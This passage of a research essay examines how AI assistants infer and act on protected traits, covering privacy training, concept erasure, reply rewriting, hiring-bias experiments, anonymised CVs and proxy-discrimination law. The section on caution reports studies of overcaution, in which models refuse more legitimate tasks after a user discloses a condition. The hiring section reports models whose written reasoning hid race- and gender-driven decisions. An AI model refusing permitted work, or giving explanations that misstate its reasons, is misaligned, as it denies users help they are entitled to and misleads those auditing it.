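More recent methods train models to judge what belongs in a message. According to an abstract that Schneier quotes, training on only 700 artificial examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without making the models worse at their tasks, and the improvement carried over to a separate test with human labels. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports the best result on CIMemories, using a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B had revealed about 26% of facts in at least one inappropriate context after 48 tasks. An earlier training method reduced this to about 21%, and the new one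 kept it below 5%.

This large improvement suggests that the poor results for instructions don't reflect a fixed limit on what models can do. But CIMemories tests whether a model withholds facts that its memory states outright and doesn't account for hints, so a model that scored below 5% might still do badly on InferPriv. When Yang and colleagues ran a model that other researchers had trained to respect contextual integrity, it disclosed fewer of the facts hidden across sessions, but it still disclosed some and completed fewer of the tasks that depended on content.

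Later training can also undo the benefit. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may start including sensitive memories where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers, who update their models often, would need to repeat the privacy tests after every update, even those unrelated to privacy.

### Erasing a trait from the activations

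Filters, walls and training do not settle whether the model represents a protected trait internally. Concept erasure targets that representation by editing the model's activations. *LEACE* (2023) gives a method with a mathematical guarantee that linear predictors cannot detect the trait in the edited activations. Linear predictors, which include most simple probes, multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, plus a constant.

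The guarantee rests on making the average activations the same for people with and without the trait. The argument is:

1. Because a linear predictor only multiplies and adds, its average output for a group equals its output for someone with the group's average activations.
2. Training penalises wrong outputs with a convex loss, which means that the penalty for an average output is never more than the average of the penalties. So the predictor can't do better on a group than it would if everyone in the group had the average activations.
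3. If both groups have the same average, everyone would then look identical to the predictor. It can't do better than giving everybody the same answer.

The converse also holds. If the averages differ, some linear predictor can do better than a constant answer, so equal averages are exactly what an eraser has to achieve. *LEACE* does this with the smallest possible change to the activations. Its formula is

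r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is a person's activations and μ is the average over everyone. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the trait, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part from x. For a trait with two values, this removes at most one direction out of hundreds or thousands, so most other information survives. On short biographies processed by the language model BERT, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

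A nonlinear classifier can still detect a trait when the average activations are the same for people with and without it. Suppose a model has a single activation, which is 3 for a quarter of the people with the trait, −1 for the rest of them, and always 0 for people without it. Both averages are 0, because ¼ × 3 + ¾ × (−1) = 0. A linear probe trained in the usual way would learn to ignore the activation, because the effects of the people at 3 and the people at −1 on its weight cancel out. But a rule that checks whether the activation is 0 would classify everybody correctly.

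Even the guarantee against linear methods doesn't extend to ranking people. In the same example, ranking them from lowest to highest activation would put the person with the trait first in 75% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still rank people better than chance when the averages are equal.

Language models are nonlinear, so a later layer could recover what a linear eraser leaves behind. *LEACE* therefore also describes applying the edit at every layer in turn. When the researchers erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of several models, the models became much worse at predicting text. Erasing random directions made little difference, which suggests that the edit can remove something a model relies on. The researchers didn't test the edit on a model's representation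 of its user, and they called for tests on much narrower concepts than parts of speech.

### Nonlinear erasure

Newer methods try to match the whole distribution of the groups' activations, not only the average. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, search for a set of directions in which the two groups have the same distribution, and discard the rest. Keeping fewer directions removes more of the trait but also more of the other information. Their measure of the difference between the groups is zero only if the distributions are identical, in which case even a nonlinear classifier couldn't tell the groups apart. In practice, they can only estimate this difference from a sample and make it small.

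In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train one network to compress a language model's activations into a code and another to rebuild them from that code. The second network also receives the person's true gender, so the code doesn't have to contain it. Training also penalizes any statistical link between the code and gender. The code then replaces the original activations.

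On biographies processed by BERT, a classifier using the code correctly predicted gender about 56% of the time, which the researchers describe as roughly chance, and profession about 74% of the time. They report that when the previous best method, Obliviator, hid gender equally well, accuracy on profession was only 56% to 61%. On activations from a Llama model, accuracy was higher for profession, at about 81%, but also for gender, at about 63%.

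Simai and colleagues prove that their method would erase the trait completely if the second network rebuilt the activations perfectly and the code were fully independent of the trait. They also assume that everything worth keeping is unrelated to the trait, which is false in cases like the halal meals, where the useful information is itself a clue to the trait. Training may not achieve perfect reconstruction or full independence either, so the evidence from real data is still that classifiers failed to recover the trait.

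*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every possible nonlinear classifier without damaging the data, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the trait in encrypted form, and an erasure method might be no better at finding it than an attacker without the key.

The methods would be harder to use on an assistant than on these biographies. For each trait, the developer would need examples of people known to have or not have it, and there are thousands of illnesses alone. Ruth's notes would also stay in the context, so the model could again infer that she has diabetes at a later layer or word. And the edit would have to remove that conclusion but keep the model's knowledge of diabetes, so that the model could still help Ruth if she asked about it. None of these experiments tried to do that.

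Erasure is still the only method here meant to prevent inference itself, as a ban would require. For now, a developer could use it to show that particular probes no longer detect a particular trait. This is useful evidence, but it falls well short of showing that the assistant has stopped inferring the trait.

### Rewriting the reply

The last chance to intervene is after the model has written its reply and before anyone reads it. Yang and colleagues gave each reply to a second model that could approve it, delete parts of it or replace it with a refusal. Disclosures fell from 13.9% of cases to none on one memory system, and from 11.1% to 0.3% on the other. A privacy instruction reduced them only to 13.2% and 5.9%.

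The share of completed tasks even rose, from about 20% to 28% on the first system, mainly because some tasks required the reply to leave out the irrelevant personal information that the checker removed. The completion rate didn't improve for tasks that depended on the content of the reply. The researchers also gave the checker information that a real one might lack about what each task permitted the model to share. The test counted only facts that a reply stated in full.

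To catch hints as well, Huang and colleagues suggest having one model guess the trait from a draft and another rewrite the parts that reveal it. They haven't tested this on their own cases. The rewriter might change Ruth's "a fridge for my insulin" to "a fridge", which would still get her the fridge. A request for a low-sugar breakfast, a fridge and fixed mealtimes together should be harder to disguise. The researchers suggest that the assistant should then explain the risk and let the user decide whether to send the message. For a message to an employer, that seems better than having a model decide, although users would soon stop reading the warnings if they appeared too often.

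A rewriter can fix only what is in the reply. If the assistant left jobs with long shifts out of Ruth's search results, the remaining list contains nothing suspicious to delete. Finding the omission would require the kind of matched-pair test described earlier.

Rewriting also can't satisfy someone who objects to the inference itself. A rewriter that looks for signs of diabetes in a draft has to make that inference too, and may make it more carefully than the assistant did. If the developer logs the rewriter's guesses, the log becomes the record of Ruth's health that a storage filter was supposed to prevent.

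## Whether not knowing a trait prevents discrimination

Even if a developer managed to stop a model from inferring Ruth's diabetes, the model might still treat her worse because of it. Experiments on language models and human employers suggest that hiding a trait sometimes prevents unfair treatment by removing its cause, but can also remove a safeguard against it.

### Race and gender in hiring decisions

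In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen real CVs from IT workers. They changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and compared how often each model recommended an interview for each group. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With simple prompts like those in earlier studies, these instructions nearly eliminated the gaps between groups.

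The gaps came back when the prompts looked more like real hiring. Adding Meta's name, location and description of its culture raised the racial gap for one model, Mistral Small, from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across all the models and scenarios, gaps reached 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description was the cause, but removing it made little difference.

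Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing first, but returned when they also had to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender. The researchers looked closely at the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found only neutral reasons in the explanations. An audit of the explanations would not have detected these changes.

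Removing names from the CVs didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers added a line to anonymised CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. But a college suggests things besides race, such as prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

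### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four open models while the models read the CVs. Their method is a relative of concept erasure. For race, it works like this at each layer of the model:

1. Average the model's activations over texts about White people, and separately over texts about Black people. These texts came from an artificial dataset, not from the CVs.
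2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number in the result by how much that activation normally varies. Scaled to a length of 1, this gives a direction, u, that runs from one group towards the other.
3. Find how far along u each group's average lies, and call the midpoint b.
4. Whenever the model processes new text, shift its activations along u until they reach b.

As a formula, the last step is

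v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where v is the original activations and ⟨v, u⟩ is their position along u. Suppose the two averages lie at 5 and 1, so the midpoint is 3. A CV at 4.5 moves back by 1.5 and a CV at 2 moves forward by 1, so both end up at 3. Everything about the activations that doesn't lie along u stays the same. The researchers made a similar edit for gender, and applied both to every word at every layer.

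The edits usually brought the gaps below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. They also worked on the CVs with college affiliations, even though the directions came from texts unrelated to colleges. This is the best evidence that the colleges affected decisions by suggesting race.

Editing the models' activations lowered their scores on a standard test of general knowledge, by less than half a percentage point for Mistral Small and Gemma 2 and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two versions of Gemma 3. Where there had been no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. But the method requires access to the activations, so an employer who uses a closed model such as Claude would need its developer to make the edits.

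### When a model overlooks race

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern, with a model that was less aware of race being more biased. The paper compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had only learned to predict text, with the aligned version, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and avoid harmful answers.

They tested the model for bias with explicit and implicit prompts. In the explicit prompt, they asked how much the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". In the implicit prompt, they gave the model the same words and asked it to pair them.

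| Measure | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agreed with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: paired "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment taught the model to reject the stereotype when asked about it, but the model followed the stereotype more often when nobody mentioned race. The researchers attribute this to the aligned model treating "black" in the implicit prompts as a colour, which doesn't trigger the caution it learned about race.

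To check this, they took the activations for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question asking whether a word refers to race or colour. In the 8B version of Llama 3, the aligned model leaned towards colour, while the base model leaned very slightly towards race. Making race obvious also changed the 70B model's behaviour. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model paired the Black name with the negative word only 38.5% of the time.

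They then made the aligned 8B model represent race by saving its activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituting them while it processed the implicit prompts. The share of stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and for weapons alone it fell from 90% to 57.5%. The substitution worked best in the model's early layers and had almost no effect in the late ones.

Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated "black" and "white" as racial terms had a larger effect, lowering the share to about 42%. This is weaker evidence about awareness, though, because the examples covered more than what the words mean. One example answer included the claim that employees of different races often experience workplace policies differently because of bias.

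The measure itself is also open to a reasonable objection, because "black" has negative associations in English as a colour. A model that pairs it with "guilty" may be reading it as a colour rather than making a judgement about people. Sun, Mao and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial. Pairing words is also very different from deciding whom to interview.

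### Why both results can hold

A cue such as a name can affect a model's answer in two ways. The model may have learned an association with the cue itself, which affects the answer whether or not the model represents the trait. The resulting gap between two groups is d, for direct. The cue may also lead the model to represent the trait, and that representation may then have its own effect, r, on the answer.

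The total gap is d + r. If a developer stops the model from representing the trait, only d remains. This narrows the gap if d is smaller than d + r in absolute value and widens it if d is larger. The table gives two invented cases in percentage points, where a negative number means the protected group does worse.

| Case | d | r | Gap if the model represents the trait | Gap if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
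| The trait drives the decision | 0 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| The trait triggers caution | −10 | +8 | −2 | −10 |

Karvonen and Marks's results fit the first case. Nearly all of the gap disappeared when they neutralised race and gender, so most of it must have depended on the model representing those traits. The word pairings fit the second case. When the model doesn't represent race, the association between "black" and bad things remains, but the caution disappears.

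The two results may have the same cause. In both studies, aligned models that could recognise race from names tended to favour Black people. The 38.5% rate in one study is below the unbiased 50%, and the hiring gaps in the other all favoured Black candidates. The caution that models learn about race could be correcting a stereotype in one setting and overcorrecting in the other, though neither study tested this.

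Neither study gave the model a user's memories, but the same distinction applies to memories. Suppose a recruitment tool has learned to associate frequent breaks with a lack of commitment. It might stop penalising Ruth for her breaks if it recognises that she takes them because of her diabetes, but it will still penalise her if it can't represent diabetes. But if the tool has learned that people with diabetes are expensive to employ, hiding her condition would protect her.

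### Caution that makes an assistant less useful

Caution can also harm the person it is meant to protect. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested this with AgentHarm, a set of 176 tasks for models that can use tools, with malicious and legitimate versions. Eight models attempted the tasks under three conditions: with no information about the user, with a short biography of a project coordinator who enjoys reading and films, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

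The table shows how often four of the models refused.

| Model | Legitimate tasks: no biography | Biography | Biography and condition | Malicious tasks: no biography | Biography | Biography and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% | 88.6% | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 15.3% | 15.9% | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
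| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 47.7% | 56.8% | 61.9% |

Adding the extra sentence to the biography raised refusals in six of the eight models on legitimate tasks and six on malicious ones. Across all eight, refusals rose by an average of about 2 percentage points on both kinds of task. So the models became slightly more cautious, but no better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones.

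After correcting for the number of comparisons, however, Yildirim found no model in which the extra sentence reliably increased refusals on either kind of task. The harmless biography accounted for much of the rise, which is odd because liking films is no reason to refuse a task. Yildirim suggests that models may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, but a safety filter that reacts to keywords could produce the same pattern.

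The results are weaker still for conditions like Ruth's. Yildirim also gave three of the models a biography that mentioned "a chronic health condition" or "a physical disability" instead. Neither mention reliably changed how well the models did on legitimate tasks or how often they refused them. On malicious tasks, the only reliable change was a 4.6-point drop in DeepSeek's completion score when the biography mentioned a physical disability.

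The users in this experiment stated their condition, so they could at least suspect the reason for a refusal. If an assistant instead inferred depression from chats about sleep and saved it as a note, the user might get more refusals without knowing why. Where a trait mainly makes a model more reluctant to help, keeping the trait from the model benefits the user.

### Results that depend on the cue

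Experiments on bias often signal a trait in only one way, such as by name. Two studies from 2026 found that the choice of signal can change the conclusion.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They chose questions whose right answer didn't depend on the user's race or gender. They signalled race through a name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation, or a note that stated the user's race outright, written like an entry in an assistant's memory.

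The kind of cue used to signal race affected the answers more than the race it signalled. The same kind of cue changed the answers for Black and White users in nearly identical ways, with a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation between different kinds of cue for the same group was only 0.66. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results about which race got the more favourable answers.

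Dialect affected answers even when a model didn't seem to infer race. When asked to guess users' race from the same prompts, OLMo 2, a small open model, never guessed that someone writing in African American dialect was Black. Yet dialect changed its answers more than those of any other model tested, by 4% to 8% depending on the task. Dialect seems to have affected the answers directly, which a ban on inferring race wouldn't prevent. This isn't certain, because a model may represent a trait that it doesn't name when asked.

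In seven of the nine combinations, though, the model's own inference about race helped to predict its answers, and it had a larger effect than the race the researchers had signalled. GPT-5.2, for example, suggested salaries about $1,240 higher when it inferred that the user was Black than when it inferred that the user was White. Blocking the inference would therefore probably remove only part of the difference in treatment.

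*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's age, gender or race in seven models, across 24 combinations of a task and a trait. Groups got reliably different results in only one combination when the cue was the user's name in the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), in nine when it was earlier conversations written by real people, and in 20 when users stated the trait in their own message. On two tasks, stating race reversed the difference between Black and White users that earlier conversations had often produced.

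This suggests that a saved note reading "user has type 1 diabetes" could change an assistant's answers more than the four scattered notes that imply it, which is another reason not to save the conclusion. But a note from memory may not have the same effect as a trait mentioned in the user's own message, which Weeber and colleagues think models may treat as a request to personalise.

It also makes matched-pair tests of assistants harder to design. A regulator who varied only the user's name might find no difference and wrongly clear an assistant that treats users differently based on their dialect or a saved diagnosis. The test should signal the trait in several ways, including through the kinds of details found in real users' memories.

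### Employers who can't see a criminal record

Economists have studied what employers do when a law hides information about applicants from them. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The laws are meant to help people with records find work. Because Black men are more likely to have a record, supporters also hoped the laws would narrow racial gaps in employment.

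Ban-the-box laws bar employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after these laws took effect. They varied whether each man had a distinctly Black or White name and whether he had a felony conviction. Employers that asked about records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without a conviction than one with a conviction.

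At companies that had to remove the question about criminal records from job applications, White applicants got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more afterwards. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers began guessing who had a record from the applicant's race, and overestimated how much the groups differ.

An invented example shows why the exaggeration matters. An employer receives applications from 100 Black men, 20 of whom have a criminal record, and 100 White men, 10 of whom have one. It interviews everyone without a record, 80 Black and 90 White applicants, so White applicants get 12.5% more interviews.

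Now a law hides the records. The employer interviews people from each group in proportion to how many it believes have no record.

| What the employer knows or believes | Black applicants interviewed | White applicants interviewed | Black applicants without a record who miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees each person's record | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Believes 20% and 10% have a record | 80 | 90 | 16 |
| Believes 40% and 10% have a record | 60 | 90 | 32 |

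If employers' beliefs about each group are accurate, the gap between the groups stays the same, but 16 Black applicants without a record lose interviews to 16 Black applicants with a record. If those beliefs are exaggerated, White applicants get 50% more interviews, and 32 Black applicants without a record lose interviews.

Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied actual employment by comparing places that adopted the laws at different times. They used a national survey from 2004 to 2014 and focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, according to their brief for the Cato Institute. They found that the laws lowered the probability of employment for young, low-skilled Black men by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. In remarks quoted by PBS, they criticise the laws' supporters for seeming to think that employers without information will assume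 the best about everyone.

Later work has weakened that finding. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in how the original study had coded the laws. The result held up in one of two surveys, but there was no significant effect in the other, which is much larger and should detect an effect of that size more easily.

Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019, by which time the laws covered many more private employers. Over the whole period they found no significant effect on young Black men's employment. They found a fall of 3 to 4 points up to 2014, but it came mostly from laws that applied only to state government jobs. They consider it implausible that laws covering so few jobs had such a large effect. The laws may also have little effect because they are weakly enforced. Kaestner and Wang cite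 a survey of the Minneapolis–St Paul area in which 21% of businesses were still asking about criminal records in 2016.

These challenges don't undermine Agan and Starr's experiment, which measured how particular companies responded to applicants after removing the question. So there is fairly good evidence that hiding a record can lead employers to judge applicants by race instead, but much weaker evidence that the laws have reduced Black men's employment overall.

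### Anonymous CVs in France

Ban-the-box laws hide applicants' criminal records but leave their race visible. A French trial instead hid personal details that can suggest traits such as race. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated the programme, in which the public employment service anonymised CVs for firms that volunteered and randomly chose which job postings would get them. The service removed details such as the candidate's name, gender, age, address and marital status, according to *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a case study from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

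The trial counted candidates as belonging to a minority if they were born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. With ordinary CVs, these candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview. With anonymous CVs, the gap grew by 10.7 points, to about 13. J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* reports that firms held about as many interviews as before, so anonymity changed who got them.

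Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that firms that volunteer for anonymous CVs may already be well disposed towards minority candidates, and anonymity stops them from favouring those candidates. Firms that discriminate had little reason to volunteer, so the trial can't show how anonymity would affect their hiring.

The other explanation is that recruiters who could see a candidate's background had made allowances for weak points in the CV. Ruth might have a six-month gap in her work history because she fell ill. A recruiter who knows about the illness may disregard the gap, while one who doesn't may take it as a sign that she is unreliable. This resembles the case of a model that responds less cautiously when it isn't given a person's race.

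### When blindness helps

Hiding a trait works best when the trait itself distorts the decision and the decision-maker has no legitimate use for it. Race in Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts is a good example. The models could still use the rest of each CV, and neutralising race and gender made their decisions more equal without making the models much worse at other things.

When decision-makers can't see a trait they still care about, they tend to rely on cruder guesses. An employer who worries about absences but can't see applicants' diagnoses may avoid anyone with a gap in their CV. That hurts people who have a gap but no illness, as well as ill people who would not have missed work.

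One remedy is to give decision-makers better evidence about what concerns them. An employer that can see a person's good attendance record has less reason to use their health to predict absences. In the ban-the-box example, the applicants who lost out were those who could no longer show that they had no criminal record. Hiding a trait would be less risky if people could still show that the decision-maker's assumption didn't apply to them.

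Hiding a trait does the most harm when knowing it was leading people to correct their judgments, as seems to have happened in the French firms. This is hard to know in advance. Anonymous CVs could restrain a hostile recruiter, but they could also keep a sympathetic one from making allowances. The same model can be too generous in response to one prompt and follow a stereotype in response to another. A company that wants to claim its recruitment tool is fair because it has no access to a trait should have to compare the tool's decisions with and without the trait.

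A personal assistant has no reason of its own to reject Ruth. If it did not know about her diabetes, she might get fewer unnecessary refusals and less patronising advice, but more answers that don't suit her needs.

### What is untested for disability

None of these experiments tested whether removing a model's representation of disability makes it treat disabled people better. Karvonen and Marks list disability among the traits they didn't study, but they cite earlier research that found language models biased against disabled job candidates, so there may well be a bias for such an edit to correct.

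Karvonen and Marks's method might not transfer easily to disability. It edits a direction in a model's activations, which is the difference between the average activations for two groups. This is simple to calculate for names that suggest Black or White candidates. But disability includes diabetes, deafness and depression, which may have little in common in a model's activations. A single direction could miss what a model associates with each condition, and a developer might need a separate direction for each. Karvonen and Marks suggest that researchers could edit several directions together for traits that don't divide neatly into two groups.

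An equal interview rate for otherwise identical CVs is a sensible target for race, but it isn't enough for disability, because a disabled applicant may also need a different interview format or a break at a set time.

To test whether hiding a disability helps, researchers could give a model three versions of the same job application to score. The first would contain nothing about Ruth's health, the second would add the four cues, and the third would add both the cues and her diagnosis. They would then rerun the second version after neutralising the model's representation of diabetes. If the cues lowered her score and the edit restored it, the inferred trait would be causing the drop. If the edit changed nothing but stating the diagnosis raised her score, the model would be penalising the cues themselves, and hiding her diabetes would leave her worse off.

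## When courts treat a stand-in as the protected trait

Suppose a recruitment tool marks Ruth down because she eats at fixed times. If a court treats the mealtimes as a stand-in for her diabetes, she can claim disparate treatment, which employers can rarely justify. If it treats them as a neutral feature, she can claim only disparate impact, and the employer can defend itself by showing that the job requires flexible hours. Courts and scholars disagree about which features count as stand-ins, and about how much it helps an employer if nobody there knew she was ill.

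### What makes a feature a proxy

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2025) sorts the existing theories into three families and tests them on two cases. In the first, the law forbids a life insurer from using genetic information, but the insurer's algorithm considers who belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. In the second, a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and it rejects a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants.

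Prince and Schwarcz define a proxy statistically, as a feature that predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. An auditor can test for this by holding the trait constant and checking whether the feature still predicts the outcome. Suppose 20% of people with the mutation make an insurance claim, compared with 2% of everyone else, and 80% of the Facebook group's members have the mutation. Members then make claims at a rate of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2%, or 16.4%, so membership helps to predict claims. But members with the mutation claim no more often than other people with the mutation, so membership is only a proxy for it. Postcodes also track wealth and income, so they would still help to predict repayment among borrowers of the same race. On this theory, they therefore aren't a proxy for race.

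The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson instead proposes an explanatory theory, on which a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of past discrimination against the group. Postcodes count because of how American cities came to be segregated. The Facebook group probably doesn't count, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even in a society that had always treated them well.

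American constitutional law uses an intentional theory. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, at a time when almost 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that this wasn't sex discrimination unless the legislature had chosen the preference "because of," not merely "in spite of," its effect on women.

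| Theory | Is the Facebook group a proxy for genes? | Is the postcode a proxy for race? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Yes | No |
| Explanatory | Probably not | Yes |
| Intentional | Only if someone chose it for that purpose | Only if someone chose it for that purpose |

Hellman thinks people use the word "proxy" in all these ways and that no fact about the word can settle which is right. It is more useful to ask whether a court should treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the trait. The answer depends partly on what discrimination is. If it means treating someone worse because of a trait, with the trait as one's reason, software will almost never discriminate by proxy, because it has no reasons of its own. If the trait only has to cause the worse treatment, unconscious bias counts as discrimination, and software can discriminate too.

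Hellman takes the causal view, and adds that the law protects traits such as race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. A feature is then a proxy if using it would express much the same thing as using the trait itself. A hiring tool that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, clearly uses a proxy for sex under this test, but a lender's use of postcodes is a less clear case. Hellman thinks a university that favours applicants whose parents didn't go to college does not use a proxy for race, even if it adopted the preference to admit more Black and Latino students.

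The theories lead to different results in Ruth's case too. Under the statistical theory, her mealtimes are a proxy if they predict absences only because of her diabetes. Under Johnson's theory, her mealtimes are unlikely to be a proxy, but a gap in her work history might be one if an earlier employer had pushed her out for being ill. Under Hellman's, a rule against hiring people who wear insulin pumps would be a proxy because it would send much the same message as a rule against hiring people with diabetes. Marking applicants down for a combination of cooler bags and mealtimes would send hardly any message, which seems to be a weakness in Hellman's test, since a model's most effective stand-ins may be combinations that nobody would recognise.

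### A numerical threshold

To avoid arguing about individual features, Keith Swisher proposes in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026) to measure the mutual information between a tool's output and the trait, meaning how much someone learns about the trait from the output. Above a set threshold, the law would presume that the tool discriminates by proxy, and the company would have to justify it.

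In Swisher's example, a tool recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black ones. The mutual information between race and recommendation is about 0.278 bits out of a possible 1, which would exceed a threshold of 0.1. This test doesn't require anyone to find out which of the tool's hundred inputs stood in for race. American agencies already use a cruder benchmark, the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate is suspect if it falls below 80% of the highest group's. In this example, the rate for Black applicants is 25% of the rate for white applicants.

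One objection is that Swisher's number can't settle what counts as a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that this is a political and moral judgement, and that testing a tool's results only shifts the judgement to how much difference between groups to allow. Swisher accepts that any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but replies that the 80% in the four-fifths rule is too.

The threshold is a bigger problem for uncommon traits. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants have type 1 diabetes, and a tool recommends half of the other 9,900. A trait this rare carries only about 0.08 bits of information in total, so no tool could exceed a threshold of 0.1. Swisher suggests dividing the score by this total and setting the limit at, say, 10%. A tool that recommended none of the 100 would then score about 12% and fail. But a tool that recommended five of them would score about 9% and pass, even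 though the other applicants would be ten times as likely to be recommended. That tool would clearly fail the four-fifths rule. The test also requires data on the trait, which few employers have for diabetes.

### When a close correlation is not enough

American courts don't treat a feature as a protected trait just because the two are correlated. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hazen Paper Company v. Biggins* (1993), the company had fired Walter Biggins at 62, apparently a few weeks before he qualified for his pension. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that a 35-year-old replaced him and that a jury awarded Biggins $565,000 for age discrimination.

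The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the firing wasn't necessarily about age. Biggins would have qualified for a pension after ten years' service, and the Court called age and years of service "analytically distinct". A worker under 40 may have spent a whole career at one firm, while an older one may have just arrived, so an employer can consider service and ignore age. Firing someone to avoid paying a pension could still break pension law. The Court also left open the possibility that an employer who uses pension status as a proxy for age breaks age discrimination law.

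An employer could say the same about Ruth's mealtimes, since plenty of people without diabetes eat at fixed times. But the reasoning in *Hazen Paper* assumes that a manager can consider one fact without thinking about the other. A model that reads about her mealtimes may also represent her as diabetic, and its written explanation may not mention this. An expert would have to test whether the model "ignored" her diabetes.

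In *Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Washington* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered how closely a stand-in has to match the protected trait. Andrea Schmitt and Elizabeth Mohundro had disabling hearing loss. Their health insurance covered cochlear implants, which weren't the treatment they needed, and excluded all other treatment for hearing loss, including hearing aids. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan of Wash*, they argued that hearing loss is a proxy for hearing disability because everyone with the disability has hearing loss. The trial court had dismissed the case because the plans treated people with hearing loss alike, whether or not it disabled them.

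The Ninth Circuit disagreed with that reasoning. It held that excluding all treatment for hearing loss would suggest discrimination against disabled people, even though people with milder hearing loss would suffer too. But this exclusion wasn't total, and implants might meet the needs of hearing-disabled people as a group. The complaint therefore failed, though the court let the women amend it. Horvitz & Levy's *ACA's nondiscrimination mandate prohibits discriminatory design of health insurance benefits* notes that they had alleged no facts showing that the "fit" between the proxy and the disability was "sufficiently close".

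A feature can include people who don't have a trait or miss people who do. Hearing loss includes everyone with a hearing disability, along with many people who don't have one. Nearly everyone who wears an insulin pump has diabetes, but many people with diabetes don't wear one. The court's remarks about a total exclusion suggest that including people without the trait isn't a defence in itself. If so, an employer whose tool rejects everyone with Ruth's four cues couldn't defend itself just by pointing to the 36 in every 100 who don't have her condition.

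### Ignorance and suspicion

Joel Hernandez had worked for a missile company for 25 years when he tested positive for cocaine in 1991 and had to resign. In 1994 he applied to be rehired, enclosing a letter from an Alcoholics Anonymous counsellor about his recovery. Joanne Bockmiller, who handled his application, rejected it. Hernandez sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which protects people with a record of a disability as well as people who currently have one. Bockmiller testified that the company never rehired people who had left for misconduct, and that she didn't know he had been an addict.

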